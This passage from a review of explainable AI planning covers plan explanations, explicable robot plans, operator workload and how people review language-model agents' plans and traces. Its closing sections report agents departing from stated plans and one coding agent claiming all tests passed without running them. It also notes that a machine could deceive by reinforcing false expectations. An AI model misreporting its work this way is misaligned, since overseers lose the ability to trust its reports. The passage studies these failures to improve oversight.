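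Chakraborti and colleagues also look for the smallest explanation that stays valid whatever else the operator learns. In this example it needs two facts, and the paper gives the torso rule and the tucking effect. The table shows that the arm rule and the tucking effect would also meet the definition. Someone who hears the first pair may still ask why the robot did not crouch. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that there can be several smallest explanations and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

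The method saves more reading in some problems than in others. When the researchers removed ten facts from the human's picture of block-stacking and rover problems in tests, one to three corrections were enough to explain the plan. In delivery problems with five missing facts, the software had to supply four or all five. Finding the smallest set of corrections can be slow, because the software may have to solve a new planning problem for every combination it tries. For four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three missing facts and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

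### When the software does not know what the operator thinks

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software already has the operator's model of the problem, in the same formal language as the planner's own. They acknowledge that in reality the software would have to learn this model. The assumption is strong, since most operators could not write down their own model.

One option is to find an explanation that works whatever she already believes. In the Fetch example, suppose the software does not know whether she has heard of the torso rule. If she has, explaining the arm rule alone would fail. Explaining both the arm rule and the tucking effect works in either case, but gives her one more fact to read. The less the software knows about her, the longer such explanations tend to become. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues also covers explanations that rely on learned expectations or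 on a typical user.

The contrastive method of Krarup and colleagues does not need a model of what the user thinks. The user and the software need only share a vocabulary for actions and objects, and the user asks about whatever she finds strange. But she has to find her own misconception. An operator who does not know the arm rule could ask why Fetch tucks in its arm, and the software would report that it found no plan without this action. She would probably guess the rule from that, but if she were missing several facts, she might have to ask many questions.

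Model reconciliation also assumes that the operator can find the best plan under her own model of the task. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on people. In a mock search-and-rescue game, 27 participants had a possibly outdated map of a building. They saw a robot's route and had to judge whether it was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, which came as corrections to the map.

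Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. The published results cover only judgements made after an explanation, so they do not show how much the explanations helped. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. In those cases the participants had no misconception to correct, so a method that only corrects misconceptions would have given them no explanation.

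In another part of the study, 22 people had to explain routes to a teammate by correcting the teammate's map. They mostly gave all the differences between the maps, and usually gave only the necessary ones when the researchers asked them to be brief. The maps were small and nobody was in a hurry, so this is weak evidence that people prefer full explanations.

### Goals that cannot all be met

Operators often ask for more than a machine can do. In the example by Fouilhé and colleagues, a family could not both cook dinner and go to the match. A useful answer lists the smallest groups of goals that conflict, so the operator knows what she would have to give up. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) mentions an approach by Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank that explains such conflicts through constraint relaxations, which show what would become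 possible if a constraint were less strict.

Take a drone that can fly for 40 minutes on a full battery. It should inspect a roof (10 minutes), a bridge (14 minutes) and a tower (16 minutes), and land with some charge in reserve:

| Reserve | Time for inspections | Smallest groups of goals that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 minutes | Roof and tower; bridge and tower |
| 12 minutes | 28 minutes | Bridge and tower |
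| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | All three together |
| None | 40 minutes | No conflict |

With a reserve of 15 minutes, the operator can inspect the tower only if she gives up the other two inspections. Reducing the reserve to 12 minutes would let her inspect both the tower and the roof, and reducing it to 10 would let her do any two of the three inspections. She can do all three only if the drone lands with an empty battery, so she should probably drop one or plan a second flight.

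The operator would learn less from a single contrastive question. If she had a 12-minute reserve and asked why the plan leaves out the tower, the planner might return a plan that includes the tower but not the bridge. She couldn't tell from that one plan whether every plan with the tower has to leave out the bridge.

When even a single goal is unreachable, it helps the operator to know where the difficulty is. Sarwar's thesis divides an unsolvable problem into smaller ones at waypoints that any solution must pass through, then analyses which points the system can reach.

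### Why a motion planner chose a path

People can often judge a path by a simple rule such as "take the shortest way". If a path breaks the rule, the cause may be the geometry of the scene, the costs the planner uses, or a setting of its algorithm. Suppose a rover drives 35 metres around some rocks, although the route through a gap between them is only 20 metres long.

- Geometry: the gap is 2.5 metres wide, but the rover needs 3 metres, including a safety margin.
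- Cost: the gap is wide enough, but 10 of the 20 metres are sand, and the planner counts each metre of sand as 3 metres of firm ground. The direct route then costs 10 + 3 × 10 = 40, which is more than 35.
- Algorithm setting: the planner builds paths from randomly chosen points on the map, and it can use the gap only if at least one point falls inside. If the gap covers 0.2 per cent of the map and the planner tries 1,000 points, it will miss the gap with a probability of 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent.

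The path looks the same in all three cases, but the operator should respond differently to each. If the gap is too narrow, she has to accept the detour or reconsider the safety margin. If sand is the reason, she can ask whether the planner penalizes it too heavily. The planner would choose the direct route if 10 + 10*s* < 35, meaning that each metre of sand counted as less than 2.5 metres of firm ground. If the planner missed the gap by chance, she should run it again with more points.

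A contrastive question, such as "Why not go through the gap?", can help the operator tell whether the planner avoided the gap because of sand, because it was too narrow, or because the planner overlooked it. The operator requires a path through the gap and compares it with the original. If sand was the reason, the new path will score worse. If the planner had overlooked the gap, the new path may score better. If the planner finds no path, the gap may be too narrow or the planner may have missed it again, so someone should check the width directly.

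The calculation for sand uses inverse optimisation, which starts from the path the operator expected and finds the terrain weights that would make it the best path. Brandao, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) apply this method to maps that divide the ground into connected areas. The answer is useful to someone who knows what the weights represent, but "sand counts as 3" will mean little to an operator who does not know why an engineer chose that number.

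### How much to explain, and when

A correct explanation can still be too much to take in at once. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested whether it helps to spread an explanation over the execution of a plan. Participants supervised a simulated rover that collected samples and took pictures, and judged for each of its 30 actions whether it was questionable. They also had to solve spatial puzzles at the same time. The introduction deliberately left out some facts, for example that the rover's storage was limited and that it had to calibrate its camera. Participants learned these facts in one of five ways:

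| When participants received the facts | Facts | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before the start | 5 | 80% | 7.3 |
| One at a time, at arbitrary moments | 5 | 75% | 8.8 |
| When needed to make sense of all actions so far | 6 | 86% | 5.3 |
| When needed to make sense of the next action | 5 | 85% | 5.3 |
| Only when no best plan in their picture would begin like the rover's | 3 | 87% | 4.9 |

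Only two of the 30 actions were wrong, and the researchers had inserted those at random. Participants who received each fact when they needed it questioned fewer good actions and rated their workload lower. Those who received the facts at arbitrary moments did worse than those who received everything at the start, so splitting up an explanation apparently helps only when the timing of each fact matches the action it explains.

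For the experiment, Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people and kept the 94 who identified the two wrong actions. The exclusion was meant to remove careless participants, but it also removed anyone whom an explanation had made too trusting. The results therefore show only that well-timed explanations prevent false alarms, not whether they help people catch bad actions.

Explanations given during execution also come too late for some decisions. In the paper's introductory example, a voice assistant helps a man get ready for work and tells him about each problem when it becomes relevant. He learns that his car has broken down only after making breakfast and packing lunch. This spares him some worry, but if taxis were scarce that morning, he would have wanted to know when he woke up. An operator who has to approve a plan in advance, as Perseverance's operators do, needs the important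 reasons before execution starts.

Another way to reduce the load is to group related facts. *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) proposes hierarchical explanations, in which the robot first explains its intention and gives details only where the person needs them. The software learns from people how much detail they want. Fetch could say that it gets into a safe travelling position before it moves. This covers the arm rule, the torso rule and the tucking effect, and would probably be less likely to need correcting after later discoveries than the arm rule alone.

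The researchers compared this method with two others in a simulated scavenger hunt and report better performance and lower cognitive load. However, their hypothesis depends on cognitive load rising and falling with the cost of replanning. If it doesn't, the comparison is weaker evidence of how hard people had to think.

### Which details people choose

The 2026 study by Krarup and colleagues looked at how people explain why one plan is worse than another. In one of its four problems, a truck must deliver cereals to a grocer and meat to a butcher. A refrigerated truck drives to the grocer first (10 minutes) and then to the butcher (15 minutes). Without refrigeration, the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the truck must cross a bridge to the butcher first (20 minutes) and then drive to the grocer (15 minutes). This adds 10 minutes of driving.

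To test whether something causes the difference, the researchers remove it from both problems and solve them again. They call this an abstraction. Two numbers describe its effect:

*convergence* = 1 − (difference between the plans afterwards) / (difference before),

*perturbation* = (change in the original plan's cost) / (original plan's cost).

If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the 25-minute route. Convergence would be 1 − 0/10 = 1 and perturbation would be 0/25 = 0, so spoilage explains the whole difference, and removing it leaves the original plan unchanged. Making all driving instantaneous would also remove the difference, but it would cut the original plan from 25 minutes of driving to none, a perturbation of 1. This is a poor explanation because it removes most of the problem as well. Removing the bridge's weight limit would change nothing for these two small trucks, so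 convergence would be 0.

Twenty people wrote 160 explanations, and 94 per cent of these corresponded to at least one abstraction, though almost any mention of a condition or a duration counted. More informatively, 123 of the explanations gave a cause, such as the meat spoiling, while 37 only described a difference, such as a longer route. People also kept their explanations short. Of the 151 that contained an abstraction, 71 had just one and only seven had more than three.

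Participants sometimes got the causes wrong. Of the 265 abstractions in their explanations, 159 accounted for the whole difference between the plans, 58 for part of it and 48 for none. Many of those 48 came from a satellite problem, where participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. This caused no delay, because the satellite could do other things at the same time. Krarup and colleagues recommend that software produce explanations like those people give, but it should be as brief as they were without repeating their mistakes. The study did not test which explanations people understand best.

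### Putting the answer into words

Several participants in the 2021 warehouse study wanted more explanation than two plans with the differences highlighted. One asked for an explanation "in the format of a sentence", and others wanted the reasons behind each change. A language model can write such sentences from the planner's output, and it can also turn an operator's question into a constraint for the planner. The operator then needs to know that the sentences match the plan and that the constraint matches the question.

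Mistakes in translating the question into a constraint are easy to miss, because the planner still gives a correct answer, but to a different question. "Why does Jerry carry pallet 2?" could be translated into a constraint that Tom must load the pallet at some point, or that Jerry must never load it. The first constraint would allow a plan in which Tom picks up the pallet, puts it down and leaves Jerry to deliver it. The software can reduce this risk by showing the operator the constraint in plain words before the planner starts.

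A fluent answer can also give a false reason. Suppose a language model writes that the altered warehouse plan takes 3.5 time units longer because Tom is slower than Jerry. A simple program could confirm the number by comparing the two plans' durations, but the reason is wrong because both robots take the same time for every action. Checking the reason requires the kind of test Krarup and colleagues used for human explanations: remove the supposed cause from both planning problems, solve them again and see whether the difference disappears. The software would have to give both robots equal speeds, find that the difference remains, and reject the sentence before the operator reads it. Making Tom faster than Jerry would not be a fair test, since it would add a new advantage.

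## Plans designed to be easier to predict

An operator usually asks for an explanation because a plan has surprised her. A planner can avoid some of these surprises by choosing a plan that she would have expected, even if it costs a little more. This approach is called explicable planning. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, define it as finding the plan with the lowest value of

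*cost* + *w* × *distance*,

where distance measures how far the plan departs from the one the operator expects. The weight *w* is the extra cost that is worth paying to reduce the distance by one.

Suppose a rover can follow plan P, which takes 10 minutes and includes four actions the operator would not expect, or plan Q, which takes 12 minutes and includes only one.

| Weight | Plan P: 10 + 4*w* | Plan Q: 12 + *w* | Planner chooses |
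|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | P |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12.5 | P |
| 1 | 14 | 13 | Q |

Q is the better choice when 12 + *w* < 10 + 4*w*, that is, when *w* > 2/3. It takes two minutes longer but avoids three surprises, so avoiding each surprise must be worth more than 40 seconds.

### Measuring the distance from an expected plan

A plan can look strange because of the order of its actions, which a count of unexpected actions can miss. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of a driverless car that changes lanes and only then turns on its indicator. A human driver would perform the same actions but indicate first, so a measure that ignores order gives a distance of zero between the two plans.

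Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also compare how each action makes the next one possible, and what state the world is in after each action. The distance between two states is

1 − (facts true in both) / (facts true in either).

Suppose changing lanes takes three sideways movements, and one plan turns the indicator on before them while the other turns it on afterwards. The only facts are the car's position and "the indicator is on". After each of the first three actions, the two plans share no facts, so the distance is 1. After the fourth, both cars are in the new lane with the indicator on, so the distance is 0. The average is 3/4, which reflects the difference a passenger would notice.

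The planner also needs information about what people expect. Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers how a driverless car should behave, and built a second model of the car from their answers. Instead of building such a model, Zhang and colleagues ask people to label each action with the task it seems to serve, or to leave it blank if they see no purpose in it. Software learns to predict the labels, and the planner then favours plans with few predicted blanks.

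Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that built towers from heavy and light blocks. The blocks looked the same, so people could not see why the robot sometimes took extra steps to avoid lifting a heavy one. Thirteen people watched the least-effort plan and the explicable plan for each of eight towers. They saw a purpose in 78 per cent of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97 per cent in the explicable ones, and rated the plans 6.9 and 9.7 out of 10 respectively for comprehensibility. The researchers had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the usual difference is probably smaller.

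In the driving study, ten people rated the explicable plan higher on all 13 test problems. That plan was less efficient than the most efficient plan in seven problems and equally efficient in the other six, so a planner can sometimes match people's expectations without losing efficiency. Both studies measured whether actions made sense to people watching, but neither tested whether people could predict what the machine would do or would notice a mistake.

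### Three aims that can conflict

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish three properties that could all make a plan easier to follow:

- An explicable plan is close to what the observer expects.
- A legible plan shows early on which goal the robot is pursuing.
- A predictable plan leaves few ways to finish once the observer has seen its first actions.

Imagine a delivery robot in a town where the streets form a grid. Its customer lives two blocks north and two blocks east. Two other customers live four blocks due north and four blocks due east. An onlooker expects the robot to take a shortest route, and there are six of these, because it can make its two moves north and two moves east in any order. All six routes are explicable, but they differ in what the onlooker knows after two blocks:

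| First two moves | Customers the robot could be visiting | Shortest ways to finish, if she knows the customer |
|---|---|---|
| North, north | Two | One |
| North, east | One | Two |
| East, north | One | Two |
| East, east | Two | One |

An early turn lets an onlooker work out where the robot is going. If she already knows the destination, she can foresee the rest of the route after the robot has travelled two blocks in a straight line. No single route can do both. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable, like the detour taken by the robot whose arm stuck out.

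An operator who set the goal herself has little use for a legible plan. Someone who works beside the robot may need one, as may an operator who supervises several robots and has lost track of which robot has which task.

### Experiments with reaching robots

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, studied a conflict between two of these aims. A robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. People should expect its hand to go straight there, but a hand that first swings away from the wrong object reveals its target sooner. (Dragan and Srinivasa call the direct motion "predictable", but it is explicable in the terms above.)

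In an online study, 432 people watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human arm. Some rated how well the motion matched their expectations on a seven-point scale, and the direct motion scored 0.8 points higher on average than the curved one. Others stopped the video when they thought they knew the target. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the curved motion got 6.75 and the direct one 5.73, while random guessing would have got 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation.

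In a second experiment, moderately exaggerating the robot's motion helped people identify its target, but exaggerating it further brought no added benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated motion were less confident halfway through and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues then had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people worked out which one the robot was reaching for in 33 per cent less time if it used the curved motion. But they did not finish the order significantly sooner, partly because some of them looked back at the robot to check their guess.

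The participants also tended to rate the curved motion as the one they would have expected. When 16 other people watched videos without doing a task, they chose the direct motion about 70 per cent of the time. Dragan and colleagues conclude that the first group had rationalised the helpful motion as the natural one. Ratings collected afterwards may therefore reflect how convenient a plan was more than what people expected beforehand.

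There is less evidence on plans whose next steps people can foresee. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants steered a small robot by smartphone while a larger robot shut down five power sources in its own order. Participants had to predict the larger robot's actions and adapt to them. The study compared the most efficient order with one designed to make the rest of the plan clear after a single action. Researchers chose that design because it had performed well in an earlier experiment.

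Predictability and explicability do not always conflict. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a planner designed only to make its next task foreseeable also produced more explicable plans. Its plans averaged 24.6 steps instead of 23.1, an increase of about 6 per cent. A program supplied the labels in these simulations, so the results show how much longer the plans became but not how the method affects people.

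### Treating the operator's attention as a limited resource

A plan made entirely of expected steps can still overload the operator if many of them happen at once. *Plan Generation for Multi-Robot Missions Requiring Active Operator Involvement* (Siboulet, Bit-Monnot and colleagues, 2024) treats the operator's attention as a constraint in the planning problem, much as other planners treat battery charge. The planner directs a team of ground robots and drones, and an operator supervises them and can take over.

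The operator can supervise only one task at a time, so the planner must not schedule two supervised tasks to overlap. The planner also limits the operator's background load, the effort of keeping in mind what all the robots are doing. Each moving robot adds 1 to this load, and each task in progress adds a number that reflects its difficulty. Periods when robots must stay out of an area also add to it. The total must never exceed a maximum that people set before the mission.

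Suppose the maximum load is 4 and there are five robots. They cannot all move at once, because the load would be 5. If one starts a task with a difficulty of 3, only one other robot can move until the task is finished.

Within these limits, the planner's first priority is to have the operator supervise as many tasks as possible, especially difficult ones. Its second is to let her watch as robots discover important places, and its third is to finish early. In a small demonstration with five robots, the fastest plan ran many tasks at once and exceeded the maximum load. The new planner spread the tasks out, so the mission took longer. It still left some tasks unsupervised because the mission required certain pairs to start at the same moment.

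Siboulet and colleagues also planned a mission based on a French Army challenge, in which robots make a route safe for a command vehicle. The mission had 13 tasks of two minutes each. The fastest plan took 970 seconds. The plan that accounted for the operator took 120 per cent longer, about 2,130 seconds, and reduced her peak load "by three", which could mean to a third or by three points. It took so much longer partly because the maximum load was lower than the number of robots.

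This evaluation took place entirely on a computer. Two teams from the challenge had reported that operators could not do their job properly with existing planners, but nobody used the new planner in the challenge or measured an operator's workload with it. The lower peak therefore shows only that the planner followed its own formula, which the researchers call simplistic. The operator would also have to stay alert for almost twenty minutes longer. The planner needed half an hour to find the plan, which is too slow for replanning during a mission of about 35 minutes.

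### The cost of doing what people expect

Explicable plans can be expensive too. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, measured this in the search-and-rescue game where 27 people judged a robot's routes using an outdated map. They compared the cheapest route, the best route on the participant's own map, and a compromise between the two:

| Route | Average cost | Average number of map corrections needed to explain it |
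|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | None |

The explicable routes cost almost three times as much as the cheapest ones. To find a compromise, the planner minimises

*corrections* + *α* × *extra cost*,

where *α* is the importance of extra cost. If the averages in the table described a single problem, the three routes would score 2.5, 1 + 3*α* and 10.5*α*. The explicable route would be best if *α* were below about 0.13, the cheapest if it were above 0.5, and the compromise in between. For example, a robot might clear some rubble to stay near the expected route and report one change to the map, instead of taking a new passage and reporting three.

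The compromise route needs a shorter explanation than the optimal route, but it still surprised participants. They asked for explanations of the two about equally often, because both looked wrong on their maps.

Some of the lost efficiency may not be a real loss. In another test by Kulkarni and colleagues, the most efficient plan had a robot carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. People preferred it to make two trips, which was less efficient but avoided the risk of a spill. They expected a sensible precaution that the robot's measure of efficiency left out. For robots that repeat the same task many times, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest redesigning the surroundings to make the expected plan more efficient.

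An efficient plan may also be useless if nobody can check it in time. Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2002) argue in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* that a Mars rover's plan must be simple enough for operators to understand and validate in a limited time. They propose that the planner prepare only for the most important things that could go wrong and leave the rest to replanning. Perseverance's team made a similar trade-off when it left some features of its planner switched off.

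### Guessing what the operator expects

Explicable planning fails if the planner is wrong about what people expect. This happened with the robot HERB, whose direct motion matched people's expectations no better than its curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One person expected it to grasp the object from above, and another thought it would push against the other object for support.

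Majority opinion only partly solves this. In the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, 16 of the 20 drivers thought that a driverless car should keep to the centre of its lane except when changing lanes. The model followed the majority, so it was wrong about the other four. On two of the eight questions, opinion was so evenly divided that the researchers left the answers out of the model.

Guessing what an operator expects is easier in factories and other places with established procedures. Software can also keep revising the guess. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes a planner that accounts for how people's expectations change as they watch the robot act. Training can bring the operator's expectations closer to what the planner does, as when Perseverance's team taught people to expect early starts. If the planner can detect that an operator has a fact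 wrong, correcting her may be better than planning around the error.

A planner can predict an operator's expectations much better once she has approved a plan, because she presumably expects that plan. Kambhampati's *Explicable Planning and Replanning for Human-in-the-loop Decision Support*, a project description for NASA, proposed software that keeps track of its earlier commitments to operators when it replans. When a planner revises an approved plan, explicable planning comes close to plan stability.

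### Whether familiar plans get less scrutiny

Operators may also give a plan less attention than it needs because it looks right. In the map game, participants asked for explanations significantly less often when the route was explicable. The method was designed to have this effect, but an operator who stops asking questions could miss a fault in a plan that looks familiar. Participants still questioned some familiar routes, but the scoring encouraged caution. None of the routes was actually impossible, so the game cannot show whether people would have noticed a bad one.

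A plan that matches what the operator expects should make some faults easier to find, because an odd step stands out among familiar ones. The planner also has to make sure that the robot can carry out the plan, whatever the operator believes. But neither helps if the operator and the planner share a mistake, such as a goal that leaves out something important.

Matching an operator's expectations can also keep her from discovering that those expectations are wrong. Suppose she wrongly believes a patch of sand is firm and expects the rover to take the direct route across it. If the rover matches her expectation and crosses slowly, she may insist on the same route on a day when the sand is too soft to cross. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could deceive people by reinforcing false expectations, and suggest that it could also deliberately do something unexpected to draw attention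 to an event.

A simpler safeguard would be for the planner to notify the operator when it has rejected a more efficient plan because she would not have expected it. She could then ask how that plan differed and learn about the sand. These notices would give her more to read, so they make most sense when the difference in efficiency is large or when the chosen plan relies on a belief that is false according to the planner's model.

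## Reviewing the plans of language-model agents

Most of the planners described so far work from an explicit list of facts, actions and constraints. A language-model agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, often works from written instructions instead. In experiments, people have often approved these agents' bad plans and accepted their wrong results, even though the agents write their plans in ordinary language, which should make them easier to review than a rover's schedule.

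### From instructions to actions

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, separates planning from acting, which makes the process easy to follow. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the example of a user who wants a spreadsheet of the latest research papers on a topic:

1. The user types the request. If it is unclear, the software asks a question.
2. A language model reads the request, sometimes along with search results or a saved plan, and writes a plan. Here it has two steps: find the papers, then put their details into a spreadsheet.
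3. The user accepts the plan, edits it or asks for another.
4. The model reads the current step and the record so far, and writes an instruction for a tool, such as the browser.
5. The tool returns a result, for example a list of what it clicked and a screenshot of the page.
6. The model reads the result and decides whether the step is complete and whether the plan needs to change.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the task is finished. If the plan needs to change, the software shows the user a new one. Other agents choose each action as they go, without a separate planning stage.

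The user approves only a small part of what the agent will do, because the model chooses most of the details after the user has accepted the plan. In a set of test tasks on live websites, the median plan had two steps. Successful runs took a median of 114 seconds, with events typically about 5 seconds apart, so a two-step plan could cover more than twenty events.

### What a scheduler has and an agent lacks

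The plan file for Perseverance's scheduler lists every constraint the scheduler will apply. An agent's constraints may be in the user's request, in a document the agent opens later, or only in the user's head. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies up at the end of a session by deleting saved data the user needed to keep. A scheduler with the constraint "keep the data" would reject any plan that included the deletion, but a language model has to infer that a sentence about keeping data also applies to tidying up.

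A language-model agent may also have no complete model of the task that anyone can query. When an activity is missing from the rover's schedule, Crosscheck can rerun the scheduler and calculate which constraints are responsible. But a user who asks an agent why it left something out gets more text from the language model, which may not give the real reason.

Finally, an agent may not do what its plan says. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a record of actions, they measured how far the agent departed from the plan:

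*divergence* = 1 − (planned steps carried out in the planned order) / (planned steps).

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but runs the test before the edit, only two of the three steps are in the planned order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The average divergence was 0.36. Agents skipped an average of 28 per cent of their stated steps.

These figures are rough. The researchers sorted actions into six broad types, so an agent that edited the wrong file still counted as following its plan. They also used a language model to extract the planned steps. In a test sample, about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text, so some of the "abandoned" steps may never have been planned.

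Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan, so these departures were not a sign of bad work. This makes sense because an agent learns more about the code as it works. But because agents can depart from their plans, approving a plan gives a user less control than approving a fixed sequence of commands.

### Trusting and editing agents' plans

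In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can tell a good agent plan from a bad one. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced unusually poor plans. Each person worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three flawed. One group could edit the plans, another could supervise each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could only watch.

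| Task | Agent's plan | Watchers who trusted the plan | Correct results, watching only | Correct results, editing and supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

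On average, 86 per cent of the watchers trusted each flawed plan and 87 per cent trusted each sound one, so their trust barely depended on the plan's quality. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan usually worked. But the flawed currency plan never worked, and 89 per cent trusted it too.

The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the currency plan failed because it put both transactions into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it carried out only one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, but it is easy to forget, and the step made sense when read as ordinary English, like the requirement in Perseverance's plan file that an activity "has not been scheduled".

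A few participants who could edit the plans got the right result because they split the currency step in two. But participants also damaged sound plans. Among those who could edit the plans but not supervise the actions, correct results for the alarm task fell from 95 to 75 per cent. Over all six tasks, involving people in both stages made no significant difference to the results (54 per cent were correct without them and 56 per cent with them), but it raised their workload and lowered their confidence. They also became no better at judging which plans to trust.

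A sound plan can still lead to a wrong result. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who supervised the agent's actions had a chance to catch this, but most did not. Across the whole study, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of late 2026, so its error rates are out of date. The participants' difficulties may persist with stronger models, which make fewer mistakes though they probably also write more convincing plans. People who rarely find a mistake may also stop looking for them.

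### Checking an agent's work afterwards

Many users would rather leave an agent to work and check the result later. They can check it by reading the agent's trace, a record of its actions and its stated reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

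In the first study, which seems to draw on the same sessions as the user study in the Magentic-UI paper, participants ran three tasks at once. Among finished attempts, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside the state, which affected the price.

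The second study tested three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist, which also took them longest. Some of the difference may be due to the tasks, which were different for each design. Participants' comments suggest that the flowchart also did worse because it makes the agent's general approach easy to see, and a sensible approach can still contain a wrong date or price. Several had accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

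In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this version with the ordinary Magentic-UI display. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a different idea on 14 people. Its software, also called HANSEL, picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and opens them as working pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. The ordinary display gave people only links to the pages. In both experiments, half of the agent's answers were wrong.

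| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues: correct final answers | 75% | 82% |
| Average time when correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Both displays saved time, though the saving was much clearer with HANSEL. Neither improved accuracy by a meaningful or statistically significant amount, but the studies were too small to rule out a useful benefit. In the Microsoft experiment, the difference was two correct judgements out of 48. With HANSEL, participants still failed to correct about a third of the wrong answers.

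The rise in people's confidence when they accepted wrong answers is more worrying. With the ordinary Magentic-UI display, people who accepted a correct answer rated their confidence at 5.1 on average, and people who accepted a wrong one rated it at 3.6, so they had some sense of when they might be mistaken. With the new display, the difference disappeared, with averages of 4.7 and 4.8. One possible reason is that the checklist put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met in the trace, even if the trace was wrong. Each average comes from only a few judgements, but a supervisor who rechecked only the answers reviewers felt unsure about would have missed many of the errors.

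HANSEL saves time because most of a trace is irrelevant to the answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 traces by hand and found that only a quarter of the steps were needed to check the result. The rest were mostly failed attempts, scrolling and dead ends. HANSEL found 86 per cent of the pages that mattered, so it sometimes left out evidence that a reviewer needed. It can also show a user when nothing supports an answer, as in one case where an agent recommended a bar from general knowledge without using any web page.

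Other tools help people find facts in long traces. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants took about a minute less to find out how an agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. However, these questions had definite answers, and a user who doesn't suspect a problem may not think to ask them.

All these participants knew they were supposed to check the agent's work, and some had a researcher sitting beside them. Several people in the Microsoft study said they would put in less effort in everyday life. Real users of a good agent will also see errors in far fewer than half of its answers. People may check less carefully when the machine is usually right, as with the complacency that investigators found at Uber.

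### What agents report about their own work

A developer who does not read the trace has to rely on the agent's final report. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the average report mentioned only 9 per cent of the agent's actions. A report has to leave some actions out; the median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The omissions matter more when the trace does not support a claim. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. The researchers could not estimate how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check them was much more lenient than a person who checked a sample.

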